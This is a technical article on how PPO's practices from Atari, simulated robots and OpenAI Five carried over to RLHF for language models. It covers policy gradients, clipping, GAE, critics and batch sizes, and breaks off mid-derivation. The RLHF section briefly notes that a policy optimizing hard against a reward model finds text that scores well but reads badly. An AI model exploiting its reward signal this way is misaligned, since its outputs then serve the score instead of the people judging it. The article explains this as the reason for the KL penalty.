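# PPO practices from games and robotics in RLHF for language models

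## Text generation as a decision problem and how PPO learns from it

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of PPO on simulated robots and 49 Atari video games. In 2019 OpenAI used PPO to fine-tune language models on human preferences, an approach now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many practices carried over with the algorithm, including using a second network to predict future reward, rescaling rewards, and training on large batches of data. How well those practices suit text depends on how closely writing a response resembles controlling a robot,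 which is formally the same kind of problem.

### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training changes the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push to the left or right. The reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track, and the episode ends when either condition fails. The rule that determines which state follows an action is called the dynamics of the environment, and in CartPole it comes from physics.

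One complete episode is a rollout. The return from step *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the policy's goal is a high expected return.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no separate policy network is needed, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Han and Hu (2026) describe the rest of the setup in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Each action appends the chosen token to the state, and a special end-of-sequence token ends the episode. Every reward before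 that token is zero, and the last reward is the score *R(x, y)* of the whole response *y* to the prompt *x*. For example, a model that answers a geography question with four tokens and then the end-of-sequence token takes five actions and receives four zeros and one score. With γ = 1, the usual setting for text, the return is the same from every position in the response.

Lambert also describes treating the whole response as a single action, which makes the episode one step long and is called a bandit problem in reinforcement learning. The basic gradient is the same either way, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But if each token is an action, it makes sense to estimate the expected score after each token, whereas one estimate per prompt is enough if the response is the action. Much of the later disagreement over PPO's components goes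 back to this choice.

### The policy gradient

Write π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to response *y*. The quantity to maximize, for one prompt, is the expected score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The score of a fixed response does not depend on θ, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities. By the chain rule, ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

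$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a sample is enough to estimate it. The algorithm generates responses, scores them, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of each sampled token, in proportion to the score. A negative score reverses the direction. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992, and PPO descends from it.

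For a robot, the probability of a rollout also includes the probabilities of the state changes, which the designer may not know. Lambert's derivation shows that taking the logarithm turns these probabilities into separate terms that do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero. The algorithm can therefore improve a policy without a model of the physics. The same formula applies unchanged to text generation, which has no physics to model.

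### Baselines

Estimates of this gradient are noisy. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and "yes" scores 11 while "no" scores 10. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit of "yes" (the raw number that the model turns into a probability) is +0.5 when the model says "yes" and −0.5 when it says "no". Multiplying by the score gives a gradient estimate of either 5.5 or −5.0 from a single sample. The average, 0.25, correctly favours "yes", but half of all samples push strongly in the wrong direction.

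Now subtract 10.5 from both scores. A "yes" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a "no" gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average has not moved and the noise is gone. The subtracted number is a baseline, and the reason that it leaves the expected gradient alone is that probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

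The step that moves *b* outside the sum requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled action. It may depend on the state. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a learned function *V(s)* that predicts the reward still to come from state *s*. The amount by which an action turns out better than the baseline is its advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where *Q(s, a)* is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. In practice PPO implementations estimate advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that blends the critic's predictions with observed rewards, while critic-free methods such as GRPO compare several sampled responses to the same prompt.

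### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient assumes that rollouts come from the current policy, so after one update they are slightly out of date. Discarding them wastes computation, especially for text. Han and Hu note that a model must generate a response one token at a time but can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response in one pass. Schulman and colleagues therefore wanted to make several updates from each batch. Repeating the plain gradient step on the same data has little theoretical justification, and they found that it often changed the policy so much that it was destructive.

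PPO first corrects for the age of the data by weighting each action with the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π<sub>new</sub> is the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>old</sub> is the one that produced the batch. PPO then limits how much the objective can gain from moving that ratio away from 1:

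$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. The table shows several possible updates for a token that had a probability of 0.20 under the old policy, with ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of the gradient |
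|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | raises the probability |
| +0.5 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 | raises the probability |
| +0.5 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.600 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −0.350 | −0.400 | −0.400 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 1.30 | −0.650 | −0.600 | −0.650 | lowers the probability |

The objective stops improving once the token's probability rises to 0.24 if the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.16 if it is negative. The last row shows why the formula takes a minimum. The token's advantage was negative, yet its probability rose, which can happen because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one changes the probabilities of others. With clipping alone, the gradient would be zero and this increase would not be corrected. The minimum uses the unclipped term because it is smaller, so the gradient still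 lowers the probability.

Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million time steps on each. They rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without any limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, which was negative because of a very poor result on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. Clipping scored 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best alternative scored 0.74 by penalizing the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the old and new policies. The results were strong evidence for limiting the update but much weaker evidence for choosing clipping over a penalty, because the margin was modest and the tasks were small and needed little compute.

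Clipping also does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one, because it only removes the incentive to move further. The implementation in *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, also stops updating on a batch once the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. Han and Hu note that PPO's objective is also approximate because the ratio corrects the probability of each action but not the probability of reaching the state in which the policy took it. For text, the prefixes in the batch are still the ones the old policy wrote, so the objective is reliable only while the two policies stay close.

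### The stages of RLHF

PPO needs a score for every response, but no formula provides one for most writing, so RLHF gets the scores from human judgments. Lambert gives InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project, as the standard example. The project trained a pretrained model in three further stages, and ChatGPT largely reused its methods.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, mostly written by people. In the second stage, people compare responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response *y*₁ to *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

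$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

InstructGPT trained its reward model on 33,000 prompts. The third stage uses 31,000 prompts: the supervised model generates responses to them, the reward model scores the responses, and PPO updates the policy.

The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that optimizes hard against it will find text that scores well and reads badly. The third stage therefore maximizes the score minus a KL penalty:

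$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, typically a frozen copy of the supervised model, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from this model in total, whereas clipping limits how fast the policy changes, because PPO replaces the old policy in its ratio after every batch. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty at each token before computing advantages. The rewards within an RLHF response are then small penalties instead of zeros, but the quality score still comes only at the end.

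More recent training often replaces the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Lambert observes that many of these setups omit the KL penalty, since such a program is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences.

### Where text differs from control

The shared formalism guarantees that PPO can run on text, but in 2019 there were good reasons to doubt that settings which worked for robots would also work for language models.

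In the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and its behaviour was random at the start. A language model begins RLHF with most of the skill it will ever have. This makes rewards easier to find, but it also means that a bad update can destroy valuable skill that a random policy doesn't have.

Rewards are scarcer in text generation than in games like CartPole, which gives one at every step. A response gets a single score, which doesn't identify the sentence that deserved it. Some games also have rare rewards, and PPO struggled on them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notorious example, it averaged 42 points at the end of training. A single final reward also changes the role of discounting. Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99 throughout, which would shrink the final score of a 500-token response to less than 1% of its size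 by the time it reached the first token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all language-model training frameworks set γ = 1, and note that a lower value creates an implicit preference for short responses.

A language model has several orders of magnitude more actions to choose from than an agent playing an Atari game. An Atari game offers at most 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of language models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A random token is usually nonsense, while a random joystick movement is usually legal, even if pointless.

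The dynamics are simpler in text than in almost any control problem. Appending a token is deterministic, and Yang and colleagues stress that all the randomness comes from the policy. Trainers can also return to the same prompt and sample another response as often as they like, which is awkward with a physical robot.

| | Simulated robots and Atari | Language models in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | Pretrained, usually also fine-tuned on examples |
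| Reward | Often at many steps, from the environment | One score at the end, from a reward model or checker |
| Actions | Up to 18 in Atari; continuous forces for robots | About 100,000 tokens |
| Dynamics | Unknown to the policy, sometimes random | Known: the state grows by the chosen token |
| End of episode | Set by the environment | Chosen by the policy, up to a length limit |
| Usual discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |

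The row on dynamics no longer holds when a language model uses tools, because a model that searches the web or runs code cannot know what will come back. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the deterministic transition of ordinary preference training with the changing environment of an agent, where tool results and user messages arrive between the model's own outputs. In the formulation of *PABU* (2026), the agent cannot observe the environment's true state and has to infer it from partial text feedback. The reward can still be sparse. In the tool-calling and coding tasks of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), it comes once, at the end, for success. Agents can therefore combine the uncertain dynamics of control with the sparse rewards of text. The policy gradient handles this uncertainty in the same way as it handles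 physics. The words of a tool's reply enter the state, but the policy did not choose them, so they belong to the dynamics and contribute no gradient term of their own.

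## The PPO recipe for Atari and simulated robots, 2015–2017

The clipped objective needs an advantage for every action, and PPO estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from earlier work on walking robots. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) combined GAE with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, to train simulated robots to run and to stand up. TRPO puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. PPO replaced that limit with clipping but kept GAE, the critic and the discount factor. OpenAI released the combination in 2017 in Baselines, its reinforcement learning library.

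### Generalized advantage estimation

The return that follows an action also depends on everything the policy does afterwards. If a robot takes a good step and then stumbles for an unrelated reason, the good step gets a poor return too. Averaging over many rollouts reduces this noise but takes a lot of simulation. Replacing the later rewards with the critic's predictions also reduces the noise, but it introduces bias, because errors in the critic make the gradient wrong on average. Schulman and colleagues considered bias the more serious problem, because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

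The simplest estimate that uses the critic looks only one step ahead. It is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *V(s<sub>t</sub>)* is the predicted return before the action, and *r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*V(s<sub>t+1</sub>)* is the prediction one step later, when the first reward is known. If the critic predicted the average return from every state exactly, the expected residual after an action would equal that action's advantage.

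Adding the next residual, discounted by γ, gives an estimate that looks two steps ahead:

$$\delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)$$

The term γ*V(s<sub>t+1</sub>)* has cancelled, because it occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation works for any number of steps *k*:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{0 \le j < k} \gamma^j \delta_{t+j} = \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) + \sum_{0 \le j < k} \gamma^j r_{t+j}$$

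A larger *k* means more observed reward, less reliance on the critic and more noise. Instead of choosing one *k*, GAE averages all of these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\Big(\hat{A}_t^{(1)} + \lambda \hat{A}_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat{A}_t^{(3)} + \dots\Big)$$

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights sum to 1. The residual δ<sub>t+l</sub> occurs in every estimate that looks more than *l* steps ahead, so its total weight is γ<sup>l</sup>(1 − λ)(λ<sup>l</sup> + λ<sup>l+1</sup> + …), which equals (γλ)<sup>l</sup>. The average therefore reduces to a single sum:

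$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

In code, this is a short loop that runs backwards from the last step, because each advantage is the current residual plus γλ times the next advantage.

At λ = 0 only the first residual remains, so the estimate has little noise but depends heavily on the critic. At λ = 1 all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus *V(s<sub>t</sub>)*. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors can add noise but not bias. Values in between trade noise against dependence on the critic. Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to papers from 1998 and 2009, and they contributed the analysis and the tests with neural networks.

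### A four-step example

The example below uses invented rewards and critic values for a four-step episode. The discount factor is 1 to isolate the effect of λ, and the value after the last step is zero because the episode is over.

| Step | Reward | Critic's value before the action | Residual (the advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.717 | 2 |
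| 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.755 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.900 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.000 | 2 |

The fourth residual is 5 + 0 − 3 = 2. At λ = 0.95, the third advantage is 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9, the second is −2 + 0.95 × 2.9 = 0.755, and the first is 1 + 0.95 × 0.755 = 1.717. At λ = 1, each advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus the critic's value, which for step 2 is 5 − 4 = 1.

The estimates differ most for the second action. It earned nothing and led from a state worth 4 to one worth 2, so its residual is −2. But the episode then ended with a reward of 5, so the action's advantage at λ = 1 is positive. If the critic's value of 2 was accurate, the action was a mistake and the later reward came from luck or from good play afterwards. If the value was too low, the action was probably fine. A single episode isn't enough to tell which is true, and λ determines how much weight the critic's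 prediction gets.

Over four steps, λ = 0.95 differs little from λ = 1, but over a long episode the difference is large. With PPO's usual γ of 0.99, γλ is 0.9405, so a residual 10 steps later has a weight of 54% and one 50 steps later about 5%.

### Why control used a discount

Both γ and λ reduce the weight of distant events, but a discount γ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic, because it changes the quantity that the policy maximizes. As Schulman and colleagues explain in the GAE paper, λ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate.

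In that paper, the goal was to maximize total undiscounted reward, and the discount was an approximation used to reduce noise. Discounting gives little weight to effects that arrive more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The simulated robots moved in steps of 0.01 seconds, so 100 steps lasted one second. That is a plausible limit for walking, because the effect of one motor push on the robot's balance soon fades. In Atari, each step normally covers four frames, so 100 steps last just under seven seconds of play.

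The discount also keeps the critic's values within a manageable range. A robot that earns 1 point per step and never falls has an infinite undiscounted return, but with γ = 0.99 its return is 100.

The experiments in the GAE paper supported high but intermediate values of both parameters. For balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 runs, the best γ was between 0.96 and 0.99 and the best λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot, over nine runs, the best γ was between 0.99 and 0.995 and the best λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The researchers tested fewer settings on two tasks that required more computation. A four-legged robot learned to walk better with λ = 0.96 than with λ = 0 or no critic. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, the critic helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results.

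These results are good evidence against λ = 0, which the researchers found too biased. The evidence for 0.95 over 1 is weaker and comes entirely from physical control tasks. In the three robot tasks, the policy also received a reward at every step, based on forward speed or head height, with small penalties for effort.

### Training the critic

The critic learns by regression: it adjusts its predictions to reduce their squared distance from a target. In the GAE paper the target was the observed discounted return. Schulman and colleagues also tried adding the estimated advantage to the critic's old prediction, and noticed no difference in performance. Baselines uses this second target:

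$$V_t^{\text{targ}} = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

The advantage estimates how far the return exceeded the old prediction, so adding that prediction back gives an estimate of the return. In the four-step example, the targets at λ = 1 are 6, 5, 5 and 5, which are exactly the total reward still to come at each step. At λ = 0.95 they are 5.717, 4.755, 4.900 and 5.000, and rely partly on the critic's later predictions. λ therefore affects what the critic learns as well as how the policy changes.

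The order of the updates matters too. If the critic trained first and fitted the latest batch perfectly, every residual would be zero, so the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. To avoid this kind of bias, the algorithm in the GAE paper computes the advantages with the old critic and updates the policy before the critic. PPO computes all the advantages and targets before its first gradient step and holds them fixed while it trains the policy and the critic.

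### The combined loss

For networks that share parameters between the policy and the critic, Schulman and colleagues combined three terms in the PPO paper:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

PPO maximizes this quantity. The first term is the clipped policy objective. The second is the critic's squared error, which is subtracted because a smaller error is better. The third is an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from becoming predictable too early. The coefficients *c*₁ and *c*₂ weight the last two terms.

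Sharing layers between the policy and the critic was attractive for Atari, where the input is an image. The same convolutional layers can detect patterns in the image for two small output layers, one for the probabilities of the joystick actions and one for the critic's prediction. This was a practical reason to replace TRPO, which OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the Baselines code described as hard to combine with shared parameters, which are common in tasks with visual input. PPO makes sharing easy because it needs only ordinary gradient steps on one loss.

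The disadvantage is that the two objectives can compete for the same layers. The ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a detailed reconstruction of the Baselines code, reports that separate networks clearly did better on simple control tasks, probably for this reason. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for their simulated robots, and Baselines does the same.

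Even when the policy and critic are separate networks, Baselines does not train them entirely independently. It limits the combined size of their gradients to 0.5, so a large error in the critic can shrink the policy's gradient. It also clips changes in the critic's predictions and rescales the robots' rewards.

### Fixed-length segments

PPO doesn't wait for episodes to finish. In each iteration it runs *N* copies of the environment for *T* steps each, trains on the resulting *NT* steps, and then continues each episode from where it stopped. The GAE sum therefore ends at the edge of the segment:

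$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The last residual, δ<sub>T−1</sub>, contains *V(s<sub>T</sub>)*, the critic's prediction for the first state after the cut. This prediction replaces the rewards the policy has not yet collected, which is why the method is called bootstrapping. If the episode ended at that point, the code uses zero instead.

The distinction matters if the earlier example is cut off after its second step. The critic gives the next state a value of 2, and bootstrapping from that value at λ = 0.95 gives the first two actions advantages of −0.9 and −2. Using a value of zero instead would give −2.8 and −4, penalizing the policy for losing future rewards that were still available. Bootstrapping avoids this mistake, but its estimates still depend on the critic. Here both advantages are negative, whereas in the complete episode the final reward of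 5 made them positive.

Segments made long games practical. An Atari episode can last 100,000 steps under the default limit in OpenAI's Gym, the standard collection of test environments. If PPO updated the policy only at the end of an episode, it would have to store the whole game, and the policy would not improve in the meantime. With segments, memory use and batch size are fixed, and training works even in an environment that never ends. All the copies of the environment can also advance together, so the policy network can choose actions for all of them in one pass.

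For robots, the segments were much longer relative to the episodes. OpenAI's Spinning Up code stops an episode after 1,000 steps by default, so a segment of 2,048 steps holds about two full-length episodes, or more if the robot falls early. Bootstrapping at the end of a segment then affects a smaller share of the data, although GAE still uses the critic's predictions at every step.

Baselines handles time limits poorly. The simulator stops CartPole after 500 steps even if the pole is still upright, and Baselines records this as a true ending with a future value of zero. The four numbers describing the cart and pole don't include the time, so the critic can receive a high target for a balanced pole early in an episode and a low target for the same state near the limit. The ICLR Blog Track article argues that the code should bootstrap at the time limit, but keeps the original behaviour to reproduce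 OpenAI's results.

### The Baselines settings

The table gives the default settings for Atari and MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for the robot tasks. The number of Atari environments comes from the PPO paper, because Baselines sets it to the number of processors in the computer.

| Setting | Atari | MuJoCo robots |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 | 1 |
| Steps per environment | 128 | 2,048 |
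| Steps per batch | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Minibatches per epoch | 4, of 256 steps | 32, of 64 steps |
| Epochs | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 16 | 320 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip range ε | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.0003 |
| Critic coefficient *c*₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy coefficient *c*₂ | 0.01 | 0 |
| Policy and critic | Shared network | Separate networks |

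The training loop in OpenAI's *ppo2.py*, the main file of this implementation, shuffles the batch at the start of each epoch and splits it into minibatches, each of which produces one gradient step. Atari uses 4 minibatches and 4 epochs, for 16 gradient steps per batch, and the robot tasks use 32 minibatches and 10 epochs, for 320. Each recorded step therefore contributes to the gradient 4 times in Atari and 10 times in the robot tasks. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the run.

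PPO reused each batch to learn more from each step of simulation. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that policy gradient methods could take millions or even billions of steps to learn simple tasks. In the PPO paper, an Atari run lasted 10 million steps and a run on the standard robot tasks lasted 1 million. With the Baselines settings, each run takes about 156,000 gradient steps, because the robot settings use ten times as many gradient steps per step of simulation. With only one gradient step per batch, the Atari run would have had fewer than 10,000 updates and the robot run fewer than 500.

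Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, when the new and old policies are identical and every probability ratio is 1. The ICLR Blog Track article recommends checking that the ratios are 1 at this step when testing new code, since any other value indicates a bug.

Schulman and colleagues did not explain why they used a smaller clip range and fewer epochs for Atari. Their comparison of clip ranges, in which 0.2 did best, covered only the robot tasks. The paper's Atari settings also differed slightly from those in Baselines. The paper used 3 epochs, or 12 gradient steps per batch, and reduced the clip range to zero during training, whereas Baselines keeps it at 0.1.

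OpenAI's implementations also differed from one another. The Spinning Up version collects 4,000 steps per batch, sets λ to 0.97, and takes up to 80 gradient steps on the policy, stopping early if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold.

### How well the recipe worked

On the robot tasks, PPO did better than TRPO and several other methods in almost every environment. The results on Atari were mixed. The main competitor was ACER, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. PPO's main advantage over ACER was that it was simpler. Schulman and colleagues ran each algorithm three times on each of 49 games. PPO had the highest average score over all of training on 30 games, against 18 for ACER, which means it tended to learn faster. But over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 games and PPO won 19.

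These comparisons tested complete algorithms. The PPO paper tested only one part of the recipe separately, the limit on policy updates, so it doesn't show how much GAE, the segment length or the number of epochs contributed.

Code changes could also have large effects. The ICLR Blog Track article compares scores on the game *Breakout*: 275 in the original paper, 114 in a 2018 benchmark of a revised Baselines version, and 409 in the article's own test of the final 2020 version. Later libraries, including Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, closely followed that final version.

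For harder robot tasks, researchers were already using much larger batches than the Baselines defaults. The GAE experiments used 50,000 steps per batch for two-legged walking and 200,000 for four-legged walking and for standing up. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run using 32 parallel environments of 512 steps each, or 16,384 steps per batch. When it also had to chase a moving target, they used 128 environments, or 65,536 steps. They split these batches into minibatches of 4,096 steps and made 15 passes over each batch, for 60 gradient steps per batch when running and 240 when chasing the target.

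## Large batches and two critic designs in OpenAI Five and Dactyl, 2018–2019

In 2018 OpenAI applied PPO to two problems much larger than the standard tests. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions. Dactyl learned in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand to a requested orientation, then did so with a physical hand. Both projects used the same distributed PPO code and kept the clipped objective and GAE. They used far more data for each gradient step than Baselines did, reused it less and discounted future rewards more slowly. The two projects made opposite choices about the critic.

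### The settings

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports the OpenAI Five settings below, and *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports the Dactyl settings. The Baselines robot settings are there for comparison.

| Setting | Baselines, robots | Dactyl | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timesteps per gradient step | 64 | 204,800 | 983,040 to 3,145,728 |
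| Average uses of each timestep | 10 | About 2 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.998 | About 0.9978, rising to 0.9998 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01, falling to 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, falling to 0 | 0.0003 | Between 0.00005 and 0.000001 |
| Policy and critic | Separate networks | Separate networks | Shared network |

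Berner and colleagues use "batch" for the data in a single gradient step, which is called a minibatch in Baselines. Their largest batch was about 49,000 times the size of the Baselines minibatch for robot tasks. Up to 1,536 GPUs each computed a gradient on their own share of the batch, and the system then averaged the gradients.

The ranges for OpenAI Five reflect ten months of adjustments during a single training run. The team then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Rerun trained for two months with 983,040 timesteps per batch and used each timestep about once. It won more than 98% of its games against the original.

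### Longer horizons with the same λ

A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps at 7.5 actions per second. With γ = 0.99, the policy would give little weight to anything more than 13 seconds ahead. Berner and colleagues therefore set the discount through a horizon in game time,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where *T* is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. They raised *H* from 60 seconds to 840 seconds over the project. To test the effect, they took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried (6–12 minutes), though the gains diminished.

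They left λ at 0.95, so GAE gave a residual 100 steps (13 seconds) after an action less than 1% weight. An action could therefore get credit for an event several minutes later only through the critic's predictions. The data also arrived in segments of 256 steps (34 seconds), with bootstrapping at the end of each one.

Most of the training used frequent rewards for events such as collecting resources. In a smaller experiment, the team rewarded only winning or losing and set the horizon to one hour (γ = 0.99996). The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, a random player scored 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the agent that beat the world champions 254. PPO could therefore learn from a single result at the end of a very long episode, though it needed a lot of data.

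### Larger batches and fresher data

Berner and colleagues measured the effect of batch size in the first week or so of training, using a baseline batch of 122,880 timesteps. A batch eight times as large reached a TrueSkill of 175 in about 2.5 times fewer updates. It used about 3.2 times as much data to reach that skill, but took less time. The researchers estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. They did not retune the learning rate for each batch size, so the benefit of larger batches may be greater than they measured.

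Dactyl gained more from a similar increase. With eight GPUs instead of one, and eight times the batch size and simulation, it learned to reach 20 goals in a row about 5.5 times faster. Doubling that larger system made it learn to reach 40 in a row about 1.8 times faster.

Reusing data hindered learning in Dota. The team kept the number of optimizer GPUs fixed and reduced the number of machines playing the game, so that each timestep was used in more gradient steps on average. Using the data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. At that speed, the run needed about as many games as before and at least twice as many gradient steps. When the data was used 6.3 times on average, the agent stopped improving before reaching a TrueSkill of 75. Fewer machines also meant fewer simultaneous games, so less varied data may have caused part of the harm.

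Old data also harmed training. In early versions of the system, each machine played a whole game before sending its data, which could by then be thousands of gradient steps out of date and often produced useless or destructive gradients. In the final system, an artificial delay of about eight parameter versions (256 gradient steps) slowed learning significantly, even though the data was only a few minutes old.

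Most of these comparisons used one run per setting and covered only early training. But heavy reuse had effects much larger than the differences between four identical baseline runs, which varied by about 2 TrueSkill points. Baselines used ten passes on small batches to save simulation, so these results don't contradict that choice. OpenAI Five could instead get more data by adding CPUs, which were often cheaper and easier to add than GPUs.

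### The gradient noise scale

A larger batch helps only while noise is a significant part of the gradient. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) used this idea to predict the largest useful batch, and tested their method on tasks including Atari and Dota.

Let *G* be the true gradient of the loss, averaged over all possible data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. An estimate from *B* independent examples has covariance Σ/*B*. If the optimizer takes a step of size η along this estimate, the expected loss is approximately

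$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{new}}] \approx L - \eta |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The term −η|*G*|² is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is the cost of overshooting, and noise makes it larger. With the best choice of η, the improvement is

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

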